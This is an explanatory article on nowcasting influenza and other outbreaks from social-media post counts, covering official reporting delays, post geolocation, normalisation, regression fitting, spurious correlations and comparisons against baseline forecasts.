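# Estimating disease outbreaks from social-media post counts, and the problem of knowing where posts come from

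## How post counts become an estimate of current cases

Social-media disease surveillance estimates how many people are ill from the number of public posts that mention the illness. Researchers have done this since about 2009, mostly for influenza and often with posts from Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). The result is usually a nowcast, an estimate of current cases that is available before the official figure. An estimate for a single city or county also depends on knowing where each post comes from, and few posts include that information.

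Estimating cases from post counts grew out of earlier work with search engines. *Scoping Review on Search Queries and Social Media for Disease Surveillance* (Bernardo, Rajic and colleagues, 2013) traces interest in such methods to H5N1 influenza in 1997 and the later SARS epidemic, which left people wanting earlier warning of a pandemic. Of the 32 studies reviewed, 23 dealt with influenza, 17 used a Google service and 10 used Twitter. The main attraction was speed. In 24 of the studies, the researchers recommended using the method chiefly to support existing surveillance, and only three studies proposed it as a replacement for official systems or for use in places that have none.

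### What health authorities count, and when they publish it

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes national influenza figures in a weekly report, FluView. A surveillance week runs from Sunday to Saturday. Under the timetable in CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, clinics, laboratories and hospitals report their numbers by the following Tuesday afternoon, and FluView comes out on Friday. A doctor's visit therefore enters the published figures six to twelve days later, depending on the day of the week it took place.

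That timetable still holds. The report of Friday 4 December 2026 covered the week before, when 30 states had high or very high levels of flu-like illness, up from 17, according to Scripps News' *Flu is spreading across the US. Here's what the CDC is seeing* (2026). The previous edition of the CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) took a little longer, covering the week ending 21 November and coming out on Monday 30 November, with Thanksgiving in between.

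Four FluView series matter most here. The last column of the table gives their values for one week of low flu activity, taken from CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025).

| Series | What it counts | What it misses | Week ending 4 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINet, a network of about 4,000 outpatient providers | Share of visits for influenza-like illness (ILI): fever with a cough or sore throat | People who do not see a doctor; which virus made the patient ill | 1.6% of visits |
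| Clinical laboratories, about 300 | Share of respiratory specimens that test positive for influenza | Anyone whose doctor orders no test | 0.4% of 48,237 specimens |
| Emergency departments, about 83% of the US total | Share of visits that end in a diagnosis of influenza | Illness too mild for an emergency visit; undiagnosed influenza | 0.2% of visits |
| Hospital admissions, from all acute care and critical access hospitals | New inpatients with a positive influenza test | The great majority of infections, which never lead to admission | 899 admissions |

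All four are published on the same Friday, but they reach CDC at different speeds. Emergency departments often send their records within 24 hours, so part of the delay comes from the publishing schedule. Hospital admissions also lag behind illness itself, because people go to hospital some time after they fall ill. Admissions capture only a small part of an epidemic. For the season up to late November 2026, CDC estimated 4.6 million illnesses and 61,000 hospitalizations, or about one hospitalization for every 75 illnesses.

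US studies of post counts usually use ILINet as their target. Until the 2021–22 season, its definition of influenza-like illness (ILI) excluded illness with a known cause other than influenza. A patient with fever, a cough and a positive COVID-19 test now counts, so a model fitted to older seasons estimates a slightly different quantity. ILINet also reports ILI as a percentage of all visits, so the figure can change when visits for other reasons change. In the week of Thanksgiving 2025, ILI visits rose by 6%, from 66,225 to 70,418, while total visits fell by 14%, according to CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season*. The unweighted percentage rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but would have reached only 2.6 if total visits had held steady.

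None of these series is a count of infections, as CDC points out. In studies that estimate "current cases", the phrase nearly always means the value that one of these series will show.

The first published value is also provisional, because late reports from providers change the totals for weeks already published. Forecasters call this backfill. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* gives an example from January 2015 for the federal region that includes New York and New Jersey. The first ILINet figure was 6.2%, which was revised to 5.6% the next week and finally to 5.0%. That drop of about a fifth is within the range given in *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*, which allows for revisions of up to 25% in either direction over as long as 40 weeks. Some revisions go mostly in one direction. *Week 1 Influenza Forecast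 for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2013) compared the first and second postings of laboratory positivity for 54 combinations of week and region. The percentage rose in 46 of them and fell in 8, perhaps because positive results took longer to report.

The national reports stopped during the federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. The last FluView before the shutdown covered the week ending 20 September, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season*. CDC resumed reporting on 14 November. Becker's Hospital Review's *ED flu visits rise in children* put the gap at nearly two months. Some other federal series took longer to resume. Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025) found that on 18 November wastewater data had still not changed since before the shutdown. The health department replied that all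 updates were returning to normal.

During the gap, the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers assembled a national picture by hand from state health department websites in *Flu and RSV begin to stir*. The data were patchy, with little from Arkansas and nothing new from Nevada since a network outage in the summer. Rivers put influenza-like illness at roughly 1–2% of outpatient and emergency visits, and when CDC filled in the missing weeks, ILINet showed 1.6% to 1.8%. A model based on posts could also have kept running through those weeks, since it needs past official figures but not current ones. However, nobody could have checked it against the national series until the middle of November.

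### Collecting and sorting posts

X offers researchers two ways to collect posts as they appear. A keyword stream delivers posts that match the researcher's rules, such as any post with the word "flu", and X says they arrive within seconds. A sample stream delivers a random 1% or 10% of posts, whatever their subject. X promises to deliver 99% of the posts in the sample streams within a minute of their creation. It now sells access to the sample streams only on its Enterprise plans.

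The keyword stream finds far more posts about illness than a random sample does, but it doesn't record how much people posted about everything else, which the later steps need. A random sample provides both counts but contains few relevant posts. In *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, Culotta (2010) analyzed about 570 million messages from September 2009 to May 2010. The word "flu" occurred in 387,405 of them, or about 7 in every 10,000. If a city's residents wrote 100,000 posts a week, a 1% sample would contain 1,000 of them, and at Culotta's rate, fewer than one on average would mention flu.

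Many posts that match a keyword don't report a current illness. An infection post reports that the author, or someone the author knows, is ill now. An awareness post is about a disease but reports no current infection, such as a comment on the news or a reminder about vaccination. Only infection posts should be counted, and a program has to separate the two types because no one can read millions of messages a week.

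Culotta took 206 messages that contained "flu", "cough", "headache" or "sore throat" and sorted them by hand into 160 that reported symptoms and 46 that did not. Culotta then used them to train a logistic regression, which weights each word by how strongly it indicates a real report and gives every new message a probability of being one. These probabilities can be turned into a count in two ways. A hard count treats each message with a probability above 0.5 as one report and drops the rest. A soft count adds up the probabilities, so a message at 0.7 contributes 0.7. The classifier was right on 84% of the messages held back from training, only a little better than the 78% it would have scored by accepting every message.

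### Four sources of location

Culotta's procedure does not sort messages by country. It uses counts from the whole collection to estimate the US clinic rate. An estimate for a state, city or county requires a location for every post it uses. Geolocation is the process of working out that location from the available information, which can come from four sources.

Exact coordinates are a latitude and longitude from the device's GPS receiver. They show where the author was when posting, to within metres, but not where the author lives.

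A place tag names an area, such as a city or a neighbourhood, and comes with a box around that area on the map. The box for Boulder, Colorado, in Twitter's *Filtering Tweets by location* measures roughly 10.5 by 14.5 kilometres. An app adds the tag by sending the identifier of a place, so the tag shows where the author is or chose to appear to be. Under X's rules of October 2026, posts made through its interface for outside programs can carry a place tag but not coordinates.

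Coordinates and place tags are both geotags, meaning locations attached to a single post. X publishes a post with a location only if the account's location services setting is on and the author adds a location. Retweets cannot have a place tag, so a count restricted to tagged posts excludes them, while a plain keyword count may include them.

Profile location is the free text that a user types into the location field of their profile. It suggests where the user lives, and it rarely changes when they travel. In 2009, shortly before geotags arrived, Twitter called this field "interesting but not very dependable" because people can write anything in it. Twitter gave "the internet" as an example of an unusable entry. For usable entries, it offered a service that turned "Denver, CO" into a county, a state and coordinates. Those coordinates represent the whole city as a single point, although they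 appear exact to about ten metres.

The last source is a place named in the text of the post, which reveals what the author is talking about. Sample searches in Twitter's guide look for the hashtag #FlagstaffFire around Boulder, because the fire burned on Flagstaff Mountain, just outside that city. A program that read the hashtag as a place name would wrongly assign the posts to Flagstaff, Arizona.

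One post can point to several places. Someone who lives in Denver may travel to Boulder and write from there about a sick friend in Chicago. Official series also differ in how they assign location. ILINet assigns a visit to the area of the clinic, while CDC's state figures for deaths use the place where the person lived. So the best source of location depends partly on which series the estimate is meant to match.

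### Why the count has to become a share

A raw count of infection posts rises when more people are ill, but also when more people use the platform, when existing users post more, or when the researcher's software collects a larger share of the stream. In April 2010 Twitter had 105 million users and was adding about 300,000 a day, or more than 8% a month. The size of Culotta's collection also varied, averaging 15.8 million messages a week but falling to 6.5 million in the smallest week. If 0.03% of messages had been infection posts every week, the count would have been 1,950 in the smallest week and 4,740 in an average one, a difference that could look like an epidemic even if no more people were ill.

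Dividing by all posts removes this effect. Culotta calls the result the query fraction, which is the number of documents that match the keywords divided by the total number in the collection. For a local estimate, both counts must cover the same place and week and use the same location rule. If an estimate for Denver locates infection posts by profile text but all posts by geotag, the two counts cover different sets of people and their ratio means little.

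Dividing by total posts has a weakness that ILINet shares. A big football match or an election can fill a platform with posts on other subjects, so the infection share falls even though just as many people are ill. This is the reverse of the Thanksgiving effect, in which the total shrinks and the share rises. Dividing also can't correct for a change in who uses the platform, if newcomers are more or less likely than existing users to mention a fever.

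### Fitting the share to official figures

A share of posts is not yet a rate of illness. The simplest conversion is a straight line:

y = a + bx

Here x is infection posts as a share of all posts in a given place and week, and y is the official rate for the same place and week, such as the percentage of clinic visits for influenza-like illness. The researcher uses past weeks with both numbers to find the values of a and b that fit the line most closely to the official rates, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. A new x then gives an estimate of y before the official rate is published.

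Suppose a region produces 2,000,000 posts in one week, of which 600 are infection posts, so x is 0.03%. If past seasons gave a = 1.0 and b = 100 per percentage point, the estimate is 1.0 + 100 × 0.03 = 4.0% of clinic visits.

The constant a is the model's estimate when nobody posts about being ill. It should be above zero, because other viruses also cause fever and a cough. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) notes that the ILINet percentage does not fall to near zero outside the influenza season. The slope b scales up the small share of posts to give the estimated rate, and it multiplies any error in that share by the same factor. If 200 of the 600 posts in the example were really comments on the news, the correct share would be 0.02% and the estimate 3.0%, so 200 misread posts among two million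 would have raised the original estimate by a full percentage point.

Culotta used a variant of the same line, replacing x and y with their logits, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%, which a plain straight line does not guarantee. Culotta fitted the line to the first 20 weeks of data and tested it on the remaining 16.

Any such model relies on the link between illness and posting staying the same as in the weeks used to fit it. A frightening news story can disrupt that link within days, and changes in the platform or its users can do so more slowly. Backfill also makes a nowcast's accuracy harder to judge. In the New York and New Jersey case from 2015, the first official figure was 6.2% and the final one was 5.0%, so a nowcast of 5.0% would have looked badly wrong at first but turned out exactly right. A fair test therefore needs to be clear about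 which version of the official figure it uses. It also needs a baseline forecast made from past official figures alone, because if the model only matches that baseline, the posts have not improved the estimate.

A surveillance week ends on Saturday night and posts are available within minutes, so a nowcast can be ready on Sunday, five days before FluView. Culotta described the official delay as one to two weeks.

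### Nowcasts, forecasts and alerts

A nowcast covers a period that has ended or is still under way. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2020) arranges COVID-19 cases in a grid, with a row for each registration date and a column for each number of days of delay. The rows for recent dates are incomplete because some reports have not yet arrived. A nowcast estimates the full total for each of these rows.

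Posts are only one way to do that. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes two others: leaving out recent weeks until their data are complete enough, or using reporting delays from earlier weeks to estimate how much data is still missing. When revisions tend to go in one direction, as those to laboratory positivity did in 2012–13, the second method can improve the first official figure without outside data.

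A forecast estimates what will happen in a period that has not begun. CDC's report of 30 November 2026 forecast between 10,900 and 41,400 new hospital admissions for influenza in the week ending 12 December, and forecast that influenza would account for between 2% and 9.2% of emergency visits. A nowcast made the same day would have estimated influenza activity in the week ending 28 November, which was over but had no published figures yet. The two are connected because a forecast starts from the latest known level, so an error in that level carries into the forecast.

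An alert is a yes-or-no signal that something has crossed a threshold. One such threshold is CDC's national baseline for ILINet, which is the average percentage in weeks with little influenza over three recent seasons, plus two standard deviations. In 2025–26 it was 3.1%. Adding a threshold turns any nowcast into an alert, but either can fail without the other. If the true rate is 3.2% and the nowcast is 3.0%, the estimate is off by only 0.2 points, but no alert is issued. Nowcasts are therefore usually measured by their distance from the official figure, while alert systems need two other measures: the share of real outbreaks they catch and their positive predictive value, the share of their alerts that are correct.

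## National post counts compared with official case data

In the most common test of post counts, researchers wait until a season is over, turn its posts into a weekly series, and measure how closely that series followed the official figures. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when two series rise and fall together, near 0 when their movements have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Most of these studies cover a whole country, which makes location fairly easy because a program that mistakes Leeds for London still puts the post in England.

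### Influenza in the United States and Britain

Culotta tested the fitted line on 16 weeks from mid-January to early May 2010. Estimates based on the word "flu" alone had a correlation of 0.84 with ILINet. Counting every message that contained "flu", "cough", "headache" or "sore throat" raised the correlation to 0.95. An earlier version of the study, which used about 500,000 messages instead of 570 million, had reached only 0.78.

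In *Tracking the flu pandemic by monitoring the Social Web*, Lampos and Cristianini (2010) compared British tweets with official flu rates. They collected about 160,000 tweets a day between 22 June and 6 December 2009, all from within 10 km of the centre of one of 54 towns and cities. The official rate was the number of people per 100,000 whom family doctors diagnosed with flu-like illness, which the Health Protection Agency published one to two weeks late. They scored each tweet by how many of 41 hand-picked terms it contained, such as "fever" and "infection", and averaged the scores for each day. These daily averages had correlations of between 0.82 and 0.86 with the official rate in five regions. When a program chose and weighted the words, the average correlation rose to 0.93, and the correlation reached 0.97 in a test on two weeks of data that the program had not used.

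Some of those tests were easier than they look because the five regions overlapped. The England and Wales region contained three of the others, and the England, Wales and Northern Ireland region contained the other four. A model fitted to one region and tested on another was therefore often tested on many of the tweets it had been fitted to.

In *The Use of Twitter to Track Levels of Disease Activity*, Signorini, Segre and Polgreen (2011) estimated weekly ILINet percentages from roughly a million flu-related tweets with US locations, posted from October 2009 to May 2010. They estimated each week with a model fitted to the other weeks of the same season. They reported errors instead of correlations, and their estimates were off by 0.28 percentage points on average and 0.93 at worst.

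In the first weeks of the pandemic, from 29 April to 1 June 2009, Signorini and colleagues observed 335 million tweets, of which about 950,000 mentioned swine flu or influenza. That share fell steadily while the number of confirmed and probable cases kept growing, so a simple count of flu tweets would have wrongly suggested for a month that the outbreak was shrinking. The researchers attributed the decline to fading public concern.

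Gesualdo, Stilo and colleagues (2013), in *Influenza-Like Illness Surveillance on Twitter through Automated Learning of Naïve Language*, tried to avoid that problem by ignoring the word "flu". They searched for tweets that combined a general symptom, such as fever or headache, with a respiratory one, such as a cough or sore throat, in medical or everyday language. Only 5,508 of the 447.6 million tweets in a 1% worldwide sample from 11 November 2012 to 27 April 2013 matched, or roughly 230 a week. After smoothing, the weekly counts still correlated at 0.981 with ILINet. Counts of tweets containing "flu" or "influenza" correlated at 0.899 and overshot the winter peak.

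Those 5,508 tweets could have come from any country. Gesualdo and colleagues suggest that the count matched data from US clinics because most tweets in English come from the United States. They tried stricter location rules on a larger collection from 27 January to 5 May 2013. Tweets that they placed in the United States by coordinates, place tag, time zone or profile gave an r of 0.980, almost the same as the 0.977 for tweets from everywhere. Using only tweets with US coordinates lowered r to 0.769, probably because these made up only about 1.4% of the collection.

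Reposts made little difference in another US collection. For *Early Stage Influenza Detection from Twitter*, Li and Cardie (2013) collected 3.6 million flu-related tweets from June 2008 to June 2010. The national correlation with official case data was 0.965 with every tweet included, and 0.974 after they removed retweets and any further tweets by the same user within two weeks.

### Ten places in two hemispheres

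In *Worldwide Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, Paul, Dredze and colleagues (2015) applied the same method to ten places from late 2011 to the spring of 2014. They used a classifier for infection posts that Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) had tried on the 2012–13 US season in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*. For each place, they divided the number of infection posts by the total number of tweets and compared the result with the local health agency's figures for flu-like illness.

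| Place | All tweets per week | Flu tweets per week | Official delay in days | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1 million | 5,846 | 6–13 | 0.81 |
| Canada | 137,608 | 544 | 6–20 | 0.74 |
| Australia | 60,332 | 304 | 12–26 | 0.65 |
| New Zealand | 9,003 | 46 | 3–10 | 0.61 |
| South Africa | 33,095 | 495 | over 30 | 0.55 |
| England and Wales | 339,387 | 1,935 | 4–11 | 0.52 |
| Scotland | 32,212 | 184 | 4–11 | 0.52 |
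| Ireland | 30,180 | 211 | 4–11 | 0.43 |
| Northern Ireland | 6,415 | 46 | 4–11 | 0.42 |
| Wales | 14,169 | 96 | 4–11 | 0.37 |

These correlations are lower than the earlier ones, but in some ways they are better evidence. Most cover about 120 weeks and parts of three winters, and the classifier learned from tweets that people had labelled by hand, so nobody chose its words to fit the official figures. The three southern countries provide a further check because their influenza season falls in the middle of the year. Counts that mostly reflected northern news, or northern tweets assigned to the wrong country, would have peaked at the wrong time. The correlations for all three countries were above 0.5, although New Zealand's covers only 45 weeks because its agency publishes nothing outside the season.

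Places with more people and more tweets generally did better, but England and Wales came sixth despite having the second-largest number of tweets. Paul and colleagues note this exception but do not explain it.

### Other diseases and other platforms

Researchers soon tried the method on diseases other than influenza. *Surveillance of Twitter Data on COVID-19 Symptoms During the Omicron Variant Period* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists work on dengue, Ebola and Zika, and a study by Chunara, Andrews and Brownstein of the 2010 cholera outbreak in Haiti. That study compared Twitter posts and online outbreak reports with the government's case counts, and used them to estimate the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects.

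Zhang and colleagues collected about 390,000 English tweets from 2022 that mentioned COVID together with a symptom such as fever or a cough. They plotted the tweets against the World Health Organization's weekly count of confirmed cases worldwide and saw some synchrony, but they give no correlation coefficient. The comparison is also loose because the worldwide count includes many countries where few people post in English.

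*Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Shen and colleagues that used about 15 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. In that study, posts that reported illness predicted COVID-19 case counts in mainland China up to 14 days ahead of the official statistics.

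Chen and colleagues then studied influenza in a single province, Guangdong, from 10 February to 14 December 2025. They collected 389,959 posts with influenza-related keywords and kept 99,158 after removing duplicates, advertisements, news and posts by institutions. The language model DeepSeek labelled 2,500 of these, and a smaller model trained on its labels picked out 29,779 infection posts. They correlated the week-to-week changes in their index with those in the province's official percentage of flu-like illness and found an r of 0.523, compared with 0.481 for a plain keyword index. With only 44 weeks of data, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.27 to 0.71 and 0.22 to 0.68, so this comparison does not show which index is better.

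Unusually, their index also divides infection posts by the influenza-related posts in the collection, not by all posts on the platform, as the share described earlier would. If infection posts and news comments both doubled in the same week, the index would not change.

### Why two winter peaks correlate

A correlation above 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because weekly disease data can easily produce high correlations. The table below shows invented data for twelve weeks of one winter. The first series is the percentage of clinic visits for flu-like illness, and the second is the number of posts about hot chocolate per 100,000 posts.

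| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu-like illness, % of visits | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Hot chocolate posts | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Hot chocolate posts and visits correlate at 0.85, but only because both series have a single peak in the middle of winter. In any week when one series rises or falls, the other stays level, and the correlation between their weekly changes is exactly zero.

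The calendar alone can also predict real case counts well. *Predicting the Flu from Instagram* (Gencoglu and Ermes, 2018) used 20,994 Instagram posts with Finnish hashtags such as #flunssa (flu), from 317 weeks between 2012 and 2018, to estimate the weekly number of flu-like cases in Finland's public primary care. A model that received only the week, month and year reached an r of 0.763 in the final 52 weeks, which were held out for testing. Adding the hashtag counts raised it to 0.954, and adding a measure of how many pictures resembled medicine boxes or ginger tea raised it to 0.963. The posts also helped cut the average error from 29 cases a week to 11. The 0.963 should be judged against the calendar model's 0.763, which required no posts.

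Successive weeks are not independent. If 5% of visits are for flu-like illness this week, next week's figure will probably be close to 5% too, so 30 weekly figures hold much less information than 30 unrelated measurements. Lampos and Cristianini made this worse by repeating each of 24 weekly official figures on all seven days, which produced 168 points, and then smoothing the result. For their lowest correlation, 0.82, they report a p-value of about 10⁻⁴¹, which is the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong if the two series were unrelated. With 24 points, the p-value would have been about one in a million, and even that assumes the weeks are independent.

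One way to deal with this is prewhitening, which removes the part of a series that its own past predicts before correlating what is left. In *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China*, which used internet searches instead of posts, a search index correlated at 0.80 with daily influenza incidence over three years, but its highest correlation after prewhitening was 0.21.

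Accounting for past weeks can also change which words seem related to influenza. *Temporal Dynamics of Influenza-Associated Anxiety Symptom Linguistic Markers on Weibo (2023-2024)* (Ou, de Bruijn and Schulz, 2026) compared 106,440 posts containing anxiety terms with the share of influenza tests that were positive. Posts about irritability had a significant correlation of −0.41 with influenza, but it disappeared in a model that accounted for past weeks. Posts about tiring easily had almost no simple correlation with influenza, but in that model they followed it by one to two weeks.

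Posts may still be useful even if their weekly changes correlate poorly with changes in official case counts, because both series are noisy from week to week. Comparing weekly changes is a harder test, so the correlation of 0.523 from Guangdong is more impressive than it looks beside the correlations of about 0.95 from 2010.

### Words chosen because they fit

A researcher who tries enough words will find some that match the official figures by luck. If there are ten weeks of independent figures, about one in 1,000 words unrelated to influenza will have a correlation of 0.85 or more with them by chance. A search for the best keyword will select that word, so its fit is guaranteed in the weeks used for the search.

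Culotta found that keywords that correlate with official flu statistics in one period may not do so in the next, and concluded that choosing keywords by that correlation is a flawed method. When messages about swine flu were excluded, those containing both "flu" and "vaccine" correlated with ILINet at 0.97 in the 20 weeks used for fitting, but at −0.30 in the next 16. The correlation for "flu" with "shot" fell from 0.92 to 0.64. For "fever" it fell from 0.86 to −0.77, which Culotta attributed to phrases such as "Bieber fever", about the singer Justin Bieber.

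Lampos and Cristianini let their program choose from 1,560 word stems taken from Wikipedia's article on influenza and a British health service page with comments from patients. Most of the 97 stems it kept in the regional tests relate to illness, but the list also includes "page", "phone" and "nation".

Bodnar and Salathé (2013), in *Validating Models for Disease Detection Using Twitter*, tested several published methods on data that should contain no information about influenza. They began with 238.5 million tweets with US coordinates from 2 October 2011 to 26 May 2012, and prepared four sets of data:

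- tweets with words such as "flu", "cough" and "fever";
- all the tweets;
- tweets with "zombie", "zed", "undead" or "living dead";
- 1,000 artificial word frequencies, made from sine waves of random wavelength with some noise added.

The researchers fitted each model to a random nine-tenths of the 34 weeks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average correlation between each model's estimates and the official percentage of US medical visits that were for flu-like illness.

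| Method | Flu words | All tweets | Zombie words | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of matching tweets | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Best single word | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Regression on many words | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Support vector regression | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Support vector regression, the method that Signorini and colleagues had used, did better with sine waves than with tweets about flu. The best single word from the zombie tweets also beat the best one from the flu tweets. Bodnar and Salathé suggest that a model may be filling in the gaps between the weeks it has already seen. This is easy to do in the invented winter above, where averaging the weeks on either side of any week from 2 to 11 gives an answer within one percentage point of the true value, without using any posts. A model with 1,000 sine waves to combine can do much the same.

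Holding out a region instead of a week does not solve the problem. When Bodnar and Salathé fitted support vector regression to nine US regions and tested it on the tenth, flu words reached 0.45, zombie words 0.43 and sine waves 0.71. Influenza moves through the regions at about the same time, so the official figures from the other nine were enough to reproduce those of the tenth, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.98.

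These results are stronger evidence against the fitting methods than against the tweets. With a plain count, which leaves little room for fitting, the zombie words scored almost nothing and the flu words scored 0.42. Gesualdo and colleagues ran the same zombie search on their own sample and got 0.292, far below the 0.981 for symptoms. But in Bodnar and Salathé's data, the count of all tweets did as well as the count of flu tweets, so the 0.42 may partly reflect overall Twitter activity. Bodnar and Salathé propose using irrelevant and random data as a baseline, because a model that does only slightly better with relevant posts has probably gained little from them.

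### Lead time over official data

Many claims of lead time mean that the estimates are available sooner than official data. Signorini and colleagues describe their estimates as one to two weeks faster than CDC's, but both series cover the same weeks. The gain is the time CDC needs to collect and publish its reports. Reporting delays vary by country, so in the ten-place comparison the gain would be between 3 and 10 days in New Zealand and more than 30 days in South Africa. Any source that is available immediately has this advantage, however accurate its estimates are.

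A stronger claim is that posts begin to rise before doctor visits do. This is plausible because people can post on the first day of a fever and see a doctor two days later. To look for this lead, researchers usually shift the post series in time and keep the shift that gives the highest correlation. *Geosocial Media's Early Warning Capabilities Across US County-Level Political Clusters* (2025) tested shifts of 7 to 42 days, separately for each COVID-19 wave and each group of counties. Keeping the highest of many correlations makes the match look closer than it is at a typical shift. And because the search started at seven days, it could not have found that posts had no lead.

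Smoothing can also introduce data that would not be available in real time. *Temporal association between influenza A and B positivity and fever-clinic visit burden*, a study of clinics in Shanghai, used seven-day averages centred on each day. The average for a Wednesday therefore includes Thursday, Friday and Saturday, which have not happened yet. For this reason, the researchers treated any lead in these averages as a description of the past, not as evidence that early warning would work.

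The same issue arises in the Guangdong study. Chen and colleagues found that infection posts peaked in week 48 of 2025 and official flu-like illness in week 49. They also dated the start of the steep rise to week 44 in the posts and week 45 in the official data. To find these start dates, they smoothed both series over seven weeks, so the full calculation for week 44 needs posts from as late as week 47, two weeks after the official rise began. The correlation between weekly changes was also highest with no shift, at 0.523, compared with 0.446 for a one-week shift. The posts may well have been slightly ahead of the official data, but the study covers only one epidemic wave, and Chen and colleagues say that the index needs testing in other seasons.

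Zhang and colleagues report that tweets revealed the COVID-19 surge of December 2022 one to two weeks before the World Health Organization confirmed it. They compared tweet counts and official case counts on a graph after adjusting the vertical axes to match, but did not define in advance what would count as a surge. Without a set threshold, it is hard to tell on which day the tweets would have triggered an alarm, or how often they would have triggered false alarms.

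### What a national correlation can establish

Correlating past post counts with official figures is an easy way to reject a poor source. If a country's post counts hardly follow its official figures over three winters, as in Wales, there is little reason to build a surveillance system on them. A good correlation over several seasons is reasonable evidence that posting and illness rise and fall together, provided the keywords were not chosen because they matched the official figures.

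Estimates can correlate closely with the true rate and still be the wrong size. For example, an estimate that is exactly double the true rate every week has a correlation of 1 with it. Gesualdo and colleagues put both of their series on a common scale before comparing them, so their correlation of 0.981 measures how closely the two match in shape over the season and does not give a percentage of visits that a health department could use.

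A strong correlation also does not mean that the people who posted were ill. Tucker, Salathé and colleagues observed that most models prioritize a strong correlation with population rates over finding out whether individual users are sick. They instead worked with people whose illness a professional had diagnosed. A count of worried but healthy users can follow an epidemic closely for a season if worry and infection peak together, and then fail, as happened in May 2009.

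In several of these studies, the researchers also chose words or fitted models using official figures from weeks after the one they were estimating. Health officials estimating the current week's level have only earlier figures. In *When Infodemic Meets Epidemic*, Asaad, Khaouja and colleagues (2025) reviewed 242 papers on social media and epidemics from 2010 to 2022 and found a vast gap between retrospective analyses and the use of their results in prospective studies.

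## Do post counts improve on a forecast made without them?

Flu levels in recent weeks already give health officials a good guide to this week's level. To find out whether post counts improve on it, a researcher adds them to a baseline forecast and compares the errors with and without them on weeks not used to fit either version.

### The baseline and the added term

Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014), in *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, ran this test on US data. Their baseline predicts the ILINet percentage from the last three published weeks:

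y(w + k) = a₁p(w − 1) + a₂p(w − 2) + a₃p(w − 3)

Here w is the current week, and y(w + k) is the final official percentage for the week that comes k weeks later. The three p values are the percentages in the latest report at the time. With k = 0 the result is a nowcast, and with a larger k it is a forecast. The second model adds one term:

y(w + k) = c·z(w) + a₁p(w − 1) + a₂p(w − 2) + a₃p(w − 3)

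The new quantity, z(w), is the flu rate estimated from the current week's tweets. Least squares sets the weights separately for each model and each value of k.

If the baseline's weights are 1.6, −0.5 and −0.1, and the last three published figures are 3.0%, 2.5% and 2.0%, latest first, the nowcast is 4.8 − 1.25 − 0.2 = 3.35%, which continues the recent rise. If flu began to decline this week, the baseline would still show a rise, but a drop in infection posts might reveal the decline.

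### Using the figures available at the time

Revisions matter because the baseline multiplies the latest figure by 1.6, which enlarges any error in it. In the same example, if CDC later corrects that figure from 3.0% to 2.7%, the baseline estimate falls by 0.48 points, to 2.87%.

A researcher who runs the test years later will usually download the corrected figures. A baseline forecast that uses them includes information nobody had at the time, so it looks more accurate than it would have been, and the posts look less useful. Paul and colleagues therefore took their inputs from CDC's archived weekly reports and used the final figures only to measure the errors. The first published figure differed from the final one by 0.137 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 0.083 points after one more week and to 0.048 after five weeks.

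A small revision to the data can move a season's peak by more than a month. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) gives an example from the region that includes New York and New Jersey. Figures issued in May 2015 put the peak of the 2014–15 season in the week of 25 January, at 5.22% of visits. The March 2018 version put it in the week of 21 December, at 5.25%.

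### What tweets added over three seasons

Paul and colleagues used tweets from 27 November 2011 to 5 April 2014 that a location program had placed in the United States. Three classifiers picked out tweets about health, then those about flu, then those that reported an infection. The researchers fitted each model to two seasons and tested it on the third, repeating this until each season had been the test season once. The table gives the average size of the nowcast error in percentage points.

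| Inputs | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the same week in earlier years | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| Tweets alone | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Official figures available at the time | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Official figures available at the time, plus tweets | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Final official figures | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Tweets alone did worse than the baseline in all three seasons. The same kind of infection count had a correlation of 0.81 with US data in the ten-place comparison, so a source can track the epidemic well and still give a worse estimate than last week's report. Adding tweets to the official figures, however, cut the average error from 0.27 to 0.19 points, or 29.6%. The combined nowcast was more accurate in 86 of 114 weeks.

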